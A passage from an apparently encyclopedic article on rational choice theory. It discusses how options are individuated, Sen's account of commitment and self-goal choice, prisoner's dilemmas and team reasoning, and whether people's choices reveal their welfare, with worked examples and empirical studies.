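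There are good reasons to accept this reply. The theory already requires the description of an option to include whatever matters to the agent, which is why Hausman would not compare coffee with beer until he knew the time of day. Leonard Savage, who developed a standard theory of choice under uncertainty in 1954, likewise wanted the description of a decision problem to include every relevant aspect. On this view, the observer made the mistake by writing "apple" on both menus.

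The theory can also still be refuted under the new description. If the guest cares only about not taking the last fruit of its kind, a basket of two apples and a basket of ten offer her the same choice, between taking nothing and taking an apple that is not the last. If she takes an apple from the basket of ten but nothing from the basket of two, when she is just as hungry and in the same company, she has made different choices from the same menu, and the new description does not remove the inconsistency.

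Bhattacharyya and colleagues turn the reply into a general method. They count choosing x from menu A and choosing x from menu B as the same option unless the two acts differ in a feature that the agent's criterion refers to. For the dinner guest, that feature is whether the fruit is the last of its kind, and for the arbitrator it is the size of each party's shortfall. The method removes the inconsistency from the apple and arbitration cases, and a similar one handles the restaurant and tea cases.

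Even so, Bhattacharyya and colleagues do not think their method answers Sen, who argued that we cannot judge whether a consistency condition is reasonable without knowing the agent's motives. An analyst who sorts the guest's acts by whether the apple is the last one has already used what he knows about her motives. He could not have found the right sorting from the two menus alone, because a guest with a superstition about even numbers would need a different one.

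### How finely may options be divided?

If an analyst may split options whenever choices look inconsistent, no choices will ever be inconsistent. The ten options, for example, make 1,013 menus of two or more. Suppose the analyst labels each option with the menu it appears on, so that fish from Monday's menu and fish from Tuesday's are different options. The ten options become 5,110, and each appears on only one menu. The consistency conditions compare choices of the same option across menus, so even choices made by rolling dice would now satisfy them.

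The philosopher John Broome called attention to this problem with the example of Maurice, which Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, examines at length. Offered a trip to Rome or a stay at home, Maurice stays at home. Between Rome and mountaineering he chooses Rome, and between mountaineering and home he chooses mountaineering. His choices go round in a circle, so no ordering fits them. Maurice explains that staying at home when he could have gone mountaineering would make him look like a coward, which is not a worry when the alternative is Rome. If we split "home" in two, his ranking is:

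home (when he could have gone to Rome), Rome, mountaineering, home (when he could have gone mountaineering).

This ranking is transitive. But splitting outcomes in this way can make any circular choices transitive, so without a limit on splitting, transitivity rules out no pattern of choice. Broome proposed two limits. On his *principle of individuation*, two outcomes count as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. His alternative, a *requirement of indifference*, lets the analyst split outcomes freely but requires the agent to be indifferent between them unless the difference justifies a preference.

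Either limit would let the dinner guest's two kinds of apple count as different options, because leaving someone else without fruit is a reason not to take one, but neither would excuse a guest who takes apples only from baskets with an even number in them. Maurice's case depends on whether looking like a coward is a good enough reason to care about the difference between his two ways of staying at home. If it isn't, the principle of individuation treats them as the same option, and his choices are circular again. The requirement of indifference keeps them distinct but makes it irrational for him to prefer one to the other.

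Broome uses these limits to argue against moderate followers of David Hume, who hold that no single preference is irrational and that reason condemns only inconsistent combinations of preferences. *Can a Humean be moderate?* (Broome 1993) concludes that this position is untenable, because Humeans who reject both limits must accept any pattern of practical choice as rational, and those who accept either limit are no longer Humeans. Economists who adopted ordinal utility to avoid judging people's tastes face the same difficulty, because they cannot say that someone chose inconsistently without a view about which differences are worth caring about.

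In 1996, James Dreier proposed a solution for Humeans. Maurice may split "home" into two options if he actually cares about the difference, whether or not he ought to. He passes Dreier's test if he would rank staying at home, as it is when the alternative is Rome, above mountaineering. He fails if he has never noticed that his choices are circular, or has noticed and doesn't care. Nobody can run this test by watching what he chooses, because whenever mountaineering is available, staying at home means turning it down. The analyst of Ana's cancelled shift had the same problem, because Ana could never choose between working and visiting her uncle with the promise lapsed.

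Mamou finds Broome's limits too strict but argues that Dreier's test picks out the wrong people. Mauricette makes the same circular choices as Maurice for a different reason. She loves skiing and Rome, but she gets homesick if she goes to Rome when she could have stayed at home. Her choices seem as reasonable as his. But she may well prefer mountaineering to staying at home however the options are described, and if so, she fails the test. Mamou concludes that standard decision theory assumes that the description of a problem captures what matters to the agent, and that a separate theory must judge whether it does.

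Mauricette's case is a good objection to using one hypothetical preference as the test, but it is less of a problem for Dreier's broader idea that the agent's own concerns should settle how to divide her options. That idea may be enough for predicting behaviour. An economist can ask Mauricette what she cares about, fix the list of options accordingly, and keep to that list when predicting her choices from menus she has not yet seen. The idea will not satisfy Broome, because someone could sincerely care about even numbers of apples, and deciding whether that person is rational requires a judgement about reasons, which no record of choices contains.

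### Norms as bans on particular choices

Bossert and Suzumura account for the dinner guest's choices without redefining her options. They represent a norm as a list of banned pairs, each made up of a menu and an option that no one may choose from that menu. "Don't take the last apple" bans the pair ({x, y}, y) but bans nothing from {x, y, z}. They require only that every menu have at least one permitted option.

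Choices are *norm-conditionally rationalisable* if there is a relation R such that, on every menu, the agent picks exactly those permitted options that R ranks at least as high as every other permitted option. The guest's choices meet this condition. From {x, y} she may take only x, so taking it doesn't show how she ranks the apple. From {x, y, z} she may take anything, and she takes y. A relation that ranks y above both x and z accounts for both choices.

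Bossert and Suzumura then rebuild the theory of revealed preference with this change. They count x as revealed at least as good as y only if the agent chose x from a menu where y was both available and permitted. Their main axiom for orderings requires the agent to choose any permitted option that is revealed at least as good as every permitted option on its menu, directly or through a chain of such comparisons. They prove that choices satisfy this axiom exactly when an ordering rationalises them, given the norm. When nothing is banned, the result reduces to the classical one.

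Earlier attempts had built one particular norm into the theory. Nick Baigent and Wulf Gaertner studied the rule of never choosing the uniquely largest item, which works for slices of cake. Bossert and Suzumura point out that a rule against taking one's uniquely favourite item makes little sense when the basket holds one apple and one orange. A guest who prefers apples need not take the orange to be polite, since everyone else at the table may prefer oranges.

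Bossert and Suzumura's framework accepts any list of bans, so it has a version of the problem of over-fine division. Suppose an analyst watches someone choose at random and then writes a "norm" that bans, on every menu, whatever she did not choose. The only permitted options are the ones she chose, so a relation that ranks everything equally rationalises all her choices. Bossert and Suzumura take the norm as given, and we can learn something about a person from their theorems only if the list of bans comes from somewhere other than her choices, such as a book of etiquette or an interview.

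The theory also treats a norm as absolute. A guest who had not eaten for two days might take the last apple, so the list would have to change with her hunger. A ranking of finely described options handles this more naturally, because hunger can move "the last apple" above "nothing".

The redescription and the norm-conditional account both fit the guest's two choices, but they differ about her preferences. On the redescription, she ranks taking the last apple below taking nothing, so she follows her ranking when she leaves it. On the norm-conditional account, she ranks taking the apple above taking nothing even when it is the last one, and leaves it because the norm forbids her to take it. If R stands for what she would like to have, she should be pleased when the host puts the last apple on her plate, as the guest at the garden party would be if someone gave him the best chair.

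## Acting against one's own goals

If the dinner guest really ranks the last apple above nothing and still leaves it in the basket, she chooses against her own ranking. Bossert and Suzumura's bans can represent that choice, but they do not explain how someone can knowingly act on anything other than her own goals. Sen thought that people often do this. Schmid (2009) observes in *Beyond Self-Goal Choice* that Sen's readers have widely accepted that choice can depart from welfare, but few have accepted that it can also depart from goals.

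### The prisoner's dilemma

Sen's main example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which the police question two prisoners separately. Each does better by confessing, whatever the other does, but both do better if both keep silent than if both confess. Many everyday situations have the same structure.

Mira and Jon, who have never met, swap flats for a week. On the last morning, each decides whether to clean the other's flat before leaving. Neither can see what the other does, they will never deal with each other again, and nobody posts reviews. Anyone who cleans loses 1 point, and the person coming home to a clean flat gains 3. If neither cleans, each scores 1. The table gives Mira's points first.

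| | Jon cleans | Jon does not clean |
|---|---|---|
| Mira cleans | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Mira does not clean | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each person's points measure how far an outcome achieves that person's goals. If Mira cares how Jon feels when he opens his door, her points already reflect it. If the points measured only her comfort, a decision to clean could show at most that she did not choose what was best for her own welfare.

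If Jon cleans, Mira gets 4 by not cleaning and 3 by cleaning. If he does not, she gets 1 by not cleaning and 0 by cleaning. Not cleaning is better for her either way, so game theorists call it her *dominant* strategy. Jon's position is the same. If both follow their goals, neither cleans and each gets 1, although each would have got 3 if both had cleaned.

That outcome is also the game's only *equilibrium*, a combination of choices in which neither player could do better by changing only their own choice. If both clean, either could go from 3 to 4 by leaving the mess instead.

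Colman (2003) reports that players in experiments cooperate more than strict rationality would permit and earn more as a result. This alone does not show that they act against their own goals, because a player who cooperates may want something besides the money experimenters usually pay, such as a fair result. In that case, the payments do not accurately represent her goals, and she is not in a prisoner's dilemma.

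### Acting as if one had other preferences

Sen (1974), in *Choice, Ordering and Morality*, asked what would happen if the players kept their goals but acted on different orderings. Besides the ordering that creates the dilemma, he considered two others. A player with an *assurance* ordering likes joint cooperation best, but would rather defect if the other player is going to defect. A player with an *other-regarding* ordering prefers to cooperate whatever the other does. For Mira, the three might look like this:

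| Rank | Her real ordering | Assurance ordering | Other-regarding ordering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | only Jon cleans | both clean | both clean |
| 2 | both clean | only Jon cleans | only Mira cleans |
| 3 | neither cleans | neither cleans | only Jon cleans |
| 4 | only Mira cleans | only Mira cleans | neither cleans |

The assurance ordering differs from Mira's real ordering only in swapping the top two outcomes. If she acts on the assurance ordering and expects Jon to clean, she cleans. If Jon acts the same way, joint cleaning becomes an equilibrium, because neither would leave the mess when expecting the other to clean. Each then gets 3 points by their real ordering instead of 1.

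Joint defection is still an equilibrium, so each player needs some confidence that the other will clean. Suppose Mira's numbers stay the same, except that joint cleaning gets 4 and Jon cleaning alone gets 3. If she thinks Jon will clean with probability p, her expected score is 4p if she cleans and 3p + (1 − p) if she doesn't, so cleaning is better when p is above one half. With other-regarding orderings, the players don't need this confidence, but Mira gets 0 if she alone acts on such an ordering.

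Cudd points out that Sen's players know what game they are playing and keep their original preferences. Other explanations of cooperation lack one of these features. In some, for example, a player mistakes a single encounter for one of a series.

It is harder to say whether acting on an ordering that isn't one's own is *rational*. Cudd argues that it can be, because people better satisfy their real preferences by doing so. This is true of Mira and Jon as a pair, but for Mira alone it depends on whether her way of choosing affects Jon's choice. If he can tell which ordering she will act on, and cleans only if she will clean too, she gets 3 points by acting on the assurance ordering and 1 by acting on her real one. If he cannot tell, she gets 4 points instead of 3 by acting on her real ordering when he cleans, and she never gets less by doing so. In that case, choosing which ordering to act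 on raises the same problem as choosing whether to clean.

Schmid quotes Sen on Japanese employees who literally work themselves to death. Sen wrote that an as-if preference "works well enough formally" for them, but that a sociological account needs more. He did not claim that an as-if ordering describes what goes on in someone's mind. A theorist can always write down an ordering that would have produced the employees' hours, but she still has to find out why they worked so long.

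### Ranking the rankings

In the same work, Sen proposed that people can rank orderings of outcomes as well as the outcomes themselves. He called a ranking of these orderings a *meta-ranking*. The flat swap has four outcomes, so Mira has 24 possible orderings without ties to rank. She might think it morally best to have the other-regarding ordering, next best to have the assurance ordering, and worst of the three to have her actual ordering.

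A meta-ranking lets us describe degrees of moral success. Suppose Mira cannot bring herself to clean for someone who might leave her own flat filthy, but does clean when she expects Jon to clean too. She falls short of her ideal but does better than if she had followed her real ordering. With a theory that gave her only one "moral ordering", we could say only that she had failed to act on it.

The standard for ranking orderings need not be moral. It could be how well they serve a religion or a political party. Sen called the apparatus a structure and not a theory, because it does not settle which ordering should come first or which one a person will act on. He said it helps people consider the merits of having other preferences, or of acting as if they had them. Cudd notices that having other preferences is different from acting as if one had them. If Mira comes to have the assurance ordering,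 her goals have changed and her choice fits them. If she only acts as if she had it, her choice goes against her goals, which are still those in the payoff table.

The economist John Harsanyi gave one person more than one preference ordering before Sen did. In *Cardinal welfare, individualistic ethics, and interpersonal comparisons of utility*, Harsanyi (1955) distinguished a person's *subjective* preferences, the ones she actually has, from her *ethical* preferences, the ones she would have if she considered the matter impersonally. He argued, in a passage that *Harsanyi's simple “proof” of utilitarianism* quotes, that impersonal preferences must follow the average of everyone's utilities if they meet the standard axioms for choice under risk.

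Suppose the points in the flat swap are utilities that we can compare between people. Under Mira's ethical preferences, joint cleaning would then have a utility of 3, cleaning by only one of them 2, and joint mess 1. If she acted on these preferences, she would clean whether or not Jon did, since her cleaning would raise the utility from 2 to 3 if he cleaned and from 1 to 2 if he didn't. If she acted on her subjective preferences, she would leave the mess.

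Sen thought two orderings were still too few. A union member who strikes out of loyalty is not following his own interests or being impartial between workers and employers, so neither of Harsanyi's orderings describes his motive.

### Whether altruism removes the dilemma

A simpler solution would be for people to care more about each other. Suppose the points measure only comfort, and Mira's goals give Jon's comfort some weight. Cleaning lowers her comfort by 1 point and raises his by 3, so she will want to clean if she counts each of his points as more than a third of one of her own. If she counts them equally, the outcome is worth 6 to her if both clean, 4 if only one does and 2 if neither does, so cleaning serves her goals better whatever Jon does.

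In a 2001 paper on Sen's work, the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argued that altruism does not remove the dilemma in general, using voting as an example. A selfish citizen has little reason to vote, since one vote almost never decides an election. An altruist who considers only what her own act will achieve should not vote either, because she could do more good by spending the hour helping someone in need. If all the altruists reason this way, the election may go to a candidate none of them wanted.

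The argument needs a qualification, because altruists have more at stake in an election than egoists do. Suppose that a vote has one chance in ten million of being decisive, and that victory for the better candidate would be worth £100 to each of 50 million people, or £5 billion in all. One vote then has an expected value of £500 to other people, which is a good return on an hour spent voting. Altruism could therefore explain why people vote in close elections, but it does much less to explain why they vote in districts that one party always wins by a wide margin.

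Unselfish people can also face a prisoner's dilemma when they care about different things. Suppose Mira raises money for a hospice and Jon for a library. Each can share a list of donors with the other, which takes 1 point from their own cause and adds 3 to the other's. Neither wants anything for themselves, but the payoff table is the same as before. The dilemma requires only that each player rank the outcomes by their own goals, whatever those are, and act on that ranking. Sen therefore looked for the solution in how people act on their goals.

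### The argument that self-goal choice cannot fail

Many philosophers think that nobody who acts at all could violate self-goal choice, the assumption that only a person's own goals guide her choices. Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. To act intentionally is to pursue a goal.
2. The goal that a person pursues in acting is her own.
3. So whenever a person acts intentionally, she pursues her own goals, and self-goal choice cannot fail.

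Sen anticipated the objection and granted that if he claimed to pursue something other than his own goals, it might appear that he was mistaken and that these other things were his goals after all.

Schmid, who defends Sen, states the argument most carefully. On his account, a goal is whatever has to be the case for someone to have done what she intended. If I intend to close the door and a draught blows it shut, my wish that it be closed may be satisfied, but my intention is unfulfilled because I didn't close it myself. I can intend to get you to close the door, but I can't intend your closing it. A person can act on another's behalf, but she can carry out only her own intentions. If goals are what fulfil intentions, nobody can pursue another person's goal without making it her own.

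Schmid adds in a note that everything depends on this meaning of "goal". If a goal is simply a state of affairs that someone wants, a person can pursue other people's goals without difficulty. This second meaning is closer to the one G requires, because G also ranks outcomes that Mira cannot produce alone. When she picks up the mop, she intends to clean the floor, but it does not follow that she ranks cleaning together above coming home to a flat that others have cleaned. So the argument proves that every intentional act has an aim of the agent's own, which Sen can accept, but leaves open whether the act is the best one by the agent's goal relation.

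The objector may reply that *something* must have moved Mira to clean, and that whatever it was is one of her goals. Some philosophers think this gets the order of explanation wrong. In John Searle's example, a man who has ordered a beer has a reason to pay for it, whether or not paying would satisfy any desire of his. If he wants to pay, it is because he recognises that reason. Searle says that recognising a reason creates a "secondary desire" to act on it. Schmid doubts that this explains how the reason gets the man to act, because people often see what they ought to do and fail to do it. Even if Searle is right, his example does not answer the objection to Sen, since an objector can accept that reasons sometimes come before desires and still insist that paying is one of the man's goals by the time he reaches for his wallet.

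The philosopher Philip Pettit made the objection in a 2005 paper on Sen, which distinguished two kinds of commitment. A *goal-modifying* commitment changes the agent's own goals in response to other people's. Suppose Mira learns that dust gives Jon asthma attacks, and comes to want his flat to be clean. Her points change, and cleaning may now be best by her own goals. A *goal-displacing* commitment leaves her goals unchanged, but she acts on someone else's goals, or a group's, instead.

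Pettit had in mind a minimal version of rational choice theory, on which people act to serve their goals as well as possible given their beliefs. The theory sets no limit on what the goals may be, so it can accommodate goal-modifying commitment. Only goal-displacing commitment conflicts with it. Pettit thought that this kind also conflicts with our ordinary idea of an agent, and that Sen should have settled for the goal-modifying kind.

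*Symposium on Rationality and Commitment* (Peter and Schmid, 2005) reports that Pettit found a flaw in the standard interpretation of rational choice theory and saw the same flaw in Sen's critique. The flaw concerns deliberation. If an agent's goals are fixed before she starts to think and simply produce her choices, then a person who stops to weigh what other people want seems to fall outside the theory. The theory can still cover her if it allows deliberation to form and revise goals. On Pettit's diagnosis, Sen was right that people have this capacity to weigh others' goals, but wrong to conclude that rational choice theory cannot account for it.

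The diagnosis fits some of what Sen wrote about self-scrutiny, but it doesn't cover a person who deliberates, finds her goals unchanged, and still declines to act on them. Sen's reply concerns such people.

### Rules that are not goals

Sen (2005), in *Why Exactly is Commitment Important for Rationality?*, argues that a person can follow rules of behaviour that go beyond pursuing her own goals, even when those goals already include concern for others. He argues that living in a society gives people reasons to consider what others are trying to do.

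Both premises are true of Omar, the passenger who stands in line although his only goal is his own comfort. He is pursuing a seat, and that goal is his own. But the rule about queuing also guides his choice, because it keeps him from pursuing the seat by the quickest means. The premises therefore don't establish self-goal choice, the claim that people base their choices *entirely* on their own goals. They establish only that an agent has some goal of her own whenever she acts.

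To close the gap, the objector has to strengthen the first premise and claim that everything that guides an intentional act is a goal. Keeping the rule would then be one of Omar's goals. We can test this by asking what else he would do to achieve it, since people usually promote their goals by whatever means they have. If his goal were that fewer people jump queues, he would jump this one if that would stop two others from jumping. Suppose he refuses. The objector might reply that his goal is that he himself never jumps a queue. He should then be willing to jump once today to avoid a situation in which he would jump five times next week. If he refuses that too, the only goal left to attribute to him is not jumping this queue now.

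The objector has now fitted the goal to the act, much as an analyst can make any choices consistent by labelling each dish with the menu it came from. Self-goal choice is then true whatever Omar does, so it no longer helps to predict what he will do. An observer who knows that he follows a rule can predict, for example, that he will stand in line on other platforms and that he won't look for seats for his fellow passengers.

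The same test distinguishes Pettit's two kinds of commitment. If Mira has made Jon's comfort one of her goals, she will probably also warn him that the boiler sticks and leave some milk in the fridge, whereas if she is just following the rule that guests clean up, she will only clean up.

Sen's denial holds if a "goal" is something an agent would promote by other means if she could, but not if any consideration that motivates her counts as a goal, as some of his critics prefer. Daniel Hausman, for example, counts commitments among the things that shape a person's preferences, so on his account a choice made from commitment cannot go against those preferences.

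Sen also has to say in what sense Omar is rational. Anderson complained that Sen offered no account of rationality on which committed action makes sense. Sen replied that she had underestimated how broadly maximising could be understood. Yet in 1986 he had described a kind of rationality that requires no maximising. On that account, a choice is rational if the agent would not reject it on reflection, and the agent might not be maximising anything, even when everything is considered. Omar's standing in line passes this test easily. Grabbing the seat might pass too, if he could accept having done it on reflection, so the account permits his restraint without explaining it.

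### Norms that people follow without noticing

Cudd states the objection as a dilemma. If a commitment moves a person from outside, the resulting behaviour does not express her agency. If it moves her from inside, it is one of her goals and so has not displaced them. Cudd responds by widening the idea of agency. She holds that being an agent means responding to norms, and that forming and pursuing a goal is only one way of doing so.

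Another way is to follow what she calls a *tacit commitment*, a norm that regulates a person's behaviour without her being aware of it. Her examples include wearing formal suits through a humid, 100°F Kansas summer and forming cliques without recognising them as cliques. She contrasts two explanations of why a student named Anil buys a mango. He may want to impress his girlfriend by cooking authentic Indian food for a fundraising dinner, in which case buying the mango serves his own goal. Or he may cook the food of his homeland out of habit, without having asked himself why. In the second case, an economist could model him as maximising his community's goal, while recognising that Anil has never adopted it.

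If someone points the norm out to Anil, it stops being tacit. He can then embrace it, making it one of his goals, or reject it. Cudd thinks the same is true of less innocent norms, such as racial prejudices that people absorb as children.

Cudd's account describes a great deal of behaviour that economists tend to ignore, but it does not refute either premise. The first premise is about acting *intentionally*, and Cudd says that people do not follow tacit commitments intentionally, so her cases fall outside the scope of the dilemma. Self-goal choice does fail in those cases, but in roughly the way it fails for the man who turns towards his office on a Saturday. Sen's most important examples involve intentional action. Someone who joins a boycott out of regard for other people's goals knows what she is doing, and would keep doing it after a friend had explained her behaviour to her.

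Cudd also acknowledges that her account is difficult to apply. She distinguishes five ways of explaining committed behaviour, including reputation, principle, displaced goals and unreflective rule-following, but there is no general theory for choosing among them in a given case. She accepts some loss of predictive power in exchange for better descriptions. That loss could be serious for an economist who wants to predict what Anil would buy if mangoes doubled in price, since he might pay the higher price if he wants to impress people, or might not notice it if he shops by habit.

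### Goals that belong to a group

The remaining replies concern the premise that the goal a person pursues is her own. Sen often linked commitment to a sense of identity with others, and Schmid finds two ideas in what he wrote about it. The first is that a person identifies with somebody else so completely that she pursues only that person's goals. Schmid thinks this defeats itself, because the harder she tries to be the other person, the clearer it becomes that *she* is trying. The second is that she identifies with a group. She remains herself but also sees herself as one of "us". She then pursues *shared* goals, which belong neither to her alone nor to some other individual.

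Schmid himself raises an obvious difficulty with this. When people act together, each of them still acts. A spectator who watches 22 players move in a coordinated way for 90 minutes and then asks when the teams will start playing has misunderstood what a team is. If a team's play consists of what its members do, each member seems to be pursuing her own goal of playing her part.

Schmid concedes this. He claims that we cannot understand the individual members' goals unless we start from the goal they share, not that people violate self-goal choice whenever they act together. When two pianists play a duet, each aims to play her part *of the duet*, rather than to play some notes while the other happens to play different ones. Their individual intentions are, in Wilfrid Sellars's phrase, "we-derivative".

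He offers two further arguments. In the first, some passers-by join forces to push a car, and one of them suddenly feels estranged from his role, so that he still thinks of pushing the car as *our* goal but no longer aims to contribute. A shared goal is therefore not simply a set of matching individual goals. The second argument is that members of a group *ought* to do their part. An obligation makes sense only if a person could fail to meet it, so having a shared goal cannot be the same as having the individual aim to contribute.

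These arguments make a good case that some goals are shared in a way that individual goals cannot capture, but they don't show anyone acting against her own goals. The pianist pursues a goal of her own, even if it depends on another. The estranged passer-by has a shared goal without a matching personal one, but Schmid does not say that he keeps pushing. If he stops, his choice fits his remaining personal goals. If he keeps pushing, we need to know why, and the shared goal would have to motivate him without becoming his aim. The objector thinks that is impossible. Schmid's reply also doesn't extend to Omar, since strangers on a platform have no joint project.

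Anderson replies that which principle of choice is rational depends on who the chooser takes herself to be. In the prisoner's dilemma, an individual who asks "What should I do?" finds that she should defect. Two people who see themselves as a pair can ask "What should we do?" The dominance argument does not apply to their question, because they are choosing between joint plans. If each cleans the other's flat, both get 3 points, and if each leaves it dirty, both get 1. Anderson holds that people who identify as members of a group should act on principles that everyone in the group could adopt.

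She therefore rejects the premise that the goal must be the individual's own, at least if "own" means a goal the individual would have apart from the group. Her reply explains why Mira would clean if she thought of herself and Jon as a pair, but it is less clear why Mira should think that way. If she does so to get more points, she is again asking what *she* should do, and the answer is to leave the mess. If she simply finds herself thinking as a member of the pair, cleaning is rational from that standpoint, but she had no particular reason to adopt it.

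Pauer-Studer thinks that Sen does not need such a demanding view of identity, and that it is enough to see a person as someone who can reflect critically on their reasons. This view is easier to defend, because nearly everyone accepts that people can do this, but it gives Mira less guidance, since she could reflect critically and still decide to leave the mess.

### Reasoning as a team

The economists Michael Bacharach and Robert Sugden turned the question "What should we do?" into a procedure that game theorists could study. In *team reasoning*, a person works out which combination of actions would be best for the group, then does her part in it. In the flat swap, the points add up to 6 if both clean, 4 if only one does and 2 if neither does. Both cleaning is best for the pair, so Mira cleans.

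A game called *hi-lo* shows how this differs from ordinary choice better than the flat swap does, because in the flat swap someone who had simply adopted the total as her goal would also clean. Suppose Mira and Jon have to meet to exchange keys, at either the café or the station, and cannot contact each other. If both go to the café, each gets 2 points. If both go to the station, each gets 1. If they go to different places, each gets 0.

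Everyone can see that Mira and Jon should go to the café, but this is hard to derive from individual reasoning. If Mira thinks that Jon will go to the café with probability p, then going there is worth 2p to her and going to the station is worth 1 − p. The café is better if p is more than one third. But Jon's choice depends on what he expects of her, which depends on what he thinks she expects of him, and so on. If each firmly expected the other at the station, both would be right to go there. Mira could assume that Jon picks at random, which would favour the café, but that means assuming he doesn't think about the problem as she does. A team reasoner avoids this difficulty. She sees that meeting at the café is the best combination for the pair, so she does her part by going there.

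Changing the players' goals would not help, since they already want the same thing. This is a strong reason to think that team reasoning is a distinct way of choosing and not just concern for others. It also challenges Pettit's distinction between modifying and displacing one's goals, because a team reasoner in hi-lo does neither. She asks what the team should do instead of what she should do as an individual.

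Bacharach and Sugden disagreed about when someone will reason like this. Bacharach thought it depends on whether she sees the situation as a problem for "me" or for "us", and that features of the situation, such as a common interest, make the second more likely. Sugden required assurance, meaning that a member has reason to do her part only if she has reason to believe that the others will do theirs. On Sugden's account, Mira is in a similar position to Sen's players with assurance orderings, who clean when they are confident enough in each other and otherwise do not.

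Team reasoners also need a view about what is good for the team. With the payoffs in the flat swap, joint cleaning gives the largest total and an equal split. If a person who left the mess while the other cleaned got 7 points instead of 4, the total would be 7, more than the 6 from joint cleaning. The pair would then have to choose between the larger total and the fairer division, and the procedure does not specify how.

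Bacharach and Sugden, like Anderson, allow an individual to act on a team's goal. Whether doing so goes against her own goals depends on the game. In hi-lo it does not, because the café is also the outcome Mira most wants for herself. In the flat swap it does, if her points are right and she would still rather come home to a clean flat without having cleaned Jon's. An observer who sees her clean Jon's flat cannot tell whether she reasoned as a member of a pair or had come to care about Jon, because either would lead her to clean it.

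To find out, the observer needs evidence about her goals that does not come from her choice in the game. The observer could ask which result she would rather hear about if chance had decided it. Letting her choose an outcome for both of them would not be enough, since she might be as reluctant to give herself the best result as the garden-party guest was to take the best chair. If she hopes to hear that only Jon cleaned, but cleans anyway when the decision is hers, then her choice goes against her goals.

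## What choices show about welfare

If the observer asks Mira and she admits that she was hoping to hear that only Jon had cleaned, he learns that she chose against her goals, but not whether cleaning left her worse off. She may have enjoyed the hour of mopping more than the film she would otherwise have watched. Similarly, a government that wants to know whether a new train line has made people better off must usually infer this from records of the tickets they bought.

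### Four premises

A person chose x when she could have had y. To conclude that x was at least as good for her, we need four premises:

- *Self-interest*: she was trying to pick whatever would be best for herself.
- *Correct belief*: she was right about what each option was and what it would lead to.
- *No error in choosing*: she picked the option that came out best by her own assessment.
- *No adaptation*: her idea of what is good for her had not shrunk to fit poor prospects.

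If she made no error, x came out at least as well as y in her assessment. Self-interest makes this an assessment of her own welfare. Correct belief means that she had the facts right, and the absence of adaptation means that she did not judge them by a standard she had lowered. (Standards can go wrong in other ways, and anyone worried about those would have to add further premises.)

Each premise can fail while the others hold. In *On Sense and Preference*, Fanciullo points out that a person may prefer to suffer a harm in someone else's place without being irrational. A woman who gives a kidney to a stranger may know exactly how the operation will harm her, and her choice is not evidence that it was good for her.

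Choices can be a poor guide to welfare when they rest on false beliefs. In *Well-Being Measurement*, Adler and Decancq (2021) describe Bob, who forms his preferences from fake news. If Bob buys an expensive water filter because of a false report about lead in the pipes, he is trying to look after himself and choosing sensibly given what he believes, but he has wasted his money.

A man may want more than anything to be well rested, and correctly judge that he would be better off in bed, yet still make the error of choosing to watch another episode.

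Adaptation is a harder case. Suppose a woman grew up in a village where girls did not go to school, and learned early not to want what she could not have. When a charity offers her free reading lessons at a convenient time, she declines. She knows what the lessons involve, considers only her own interests and makes no mistake in choosing. Philosophers call such preferences *adaptive*. Fumagalli (2025), in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, cites the philosopher Natalie Stoljar on people who, through adaptation, come to prefer options that damage their welfare.

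Whether the woman has misjudged her own good depends on what welfare is. She may be right to decline the lessons if welfare consists in feeling content, but she is wrong if being able to read makes a life go better however the person feels about it. An observer would also have to tell her apart from a neighbour who declines because she dislikes classrooms. The two women came by their preferences in different ways, and a record of who attended the lessons does not include that information.

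When a premise fails, the inference from choice to welfare loses its support, but its conclusion may still be true. The kidney donor might find that donating made her happier than anything else she ever did. Finding out how often choice and welfare differ therefore requires measurement, and the two studies below took different approaches.

### Choosing more pain

In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (1993), Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues asked 32 male students to hold a hand in painfully cold water on two occasions. In the short trial, the water stayed at 14°C for 60 seconds. In the long trial, the student used his other hand and did the same, then kept it in the water for 30 more seconds while the temperature rose to about 15°C, which was still unpleasant. The experimenters varied the order of the trials and which hand was used for each. They told the students to expect a third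 trial and let them choose which of the first two to repeat.

The long trial contained all the pain of the short one plus some extra. If the students had chosen so as to minimise pain, none would have picked it, but 22 of the 32 did.

During each trial, the students turned a dial to report their discomfort on a scale from 0 to 14. Average discomfort at 60 seconds was 8.44 in the short trial and 8.34 in the long one, and it fell by 2.65 over the last 30 seconds of the long trial. Of the 21 students whose discomfort fell by at least two points, 17 chose the long trial. The other 11, who felt little or no relief, split almost evenly. In a repeat of the experiment without the dial, 24 of 37 people chose the long trial.

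Kahneman and colleagues explain the result by how people judge a past episode, which is roughly by the average of its worst and final moments, with little weight given to how long it lasted. In an earlier study, colonoscopies lasted between 4 and 69 minutes, and their length made no significant difference to how bad patients later said they had been. The long cold-water trial had the same worst moment as the short one and a milder end, so the students remembered it as less unpleasant. Most of them knew that it had lasted longer, and one said, on comparing the durations, that his choice didn't seem to make much sense.

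A defender of the students could say that their choice was not a mistake, because memories also affect welfare and a milder memory might be worth 30 seconds of discomfort. Kahneman and colleagues answer that nothing the students said suggested they were making this trade. They also doubt that a student who had reached the 60-second mark would have kept his hand in the water if someone had offered him a towel. That is very plausible, though they did not test it. If they are right, the premise that failed is that people have correct beliefs about their options, and it failed even though the students had felt both options within the past half hour or so. Experience is usually the best information people can have about their options, but here it misled most of those who relied on it.

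The study suggests that doctors could give patients a better memory of a painful procedure by adding a period of milder pain at the end. Few patients would agree to this if a doctor described it in advance, but most patients who had experienced both versions would choose the longer one again. Kahneman and colleagues thought there might be no straightforward answer to which preference should count. Perrett (1999) replied in *Preferring more pain to less* that the results pose no serious ethical dilemma.

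### Choosing against one's own forecast

The students in the cold-water study thought they were choosing the easier trial. Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012), in *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, looked for people who would choose an option they didn't expect to be better for them. They surveyed 2,699 people: 1,066 patients in a Denver doctor's waiting room, 1,000 American adults by telephone and 633 Cornell students. Each respondent read descriptions of choices drawn from a set of 13, each between two options. One choice was between a job paying $80,000 with 7.5 hours of sleep a night and a job paying $140,000 with 6 hours. In most versions of the survey, respondents said both which option they would choose and which would give them a happier life, or answered a similar question about well-being.

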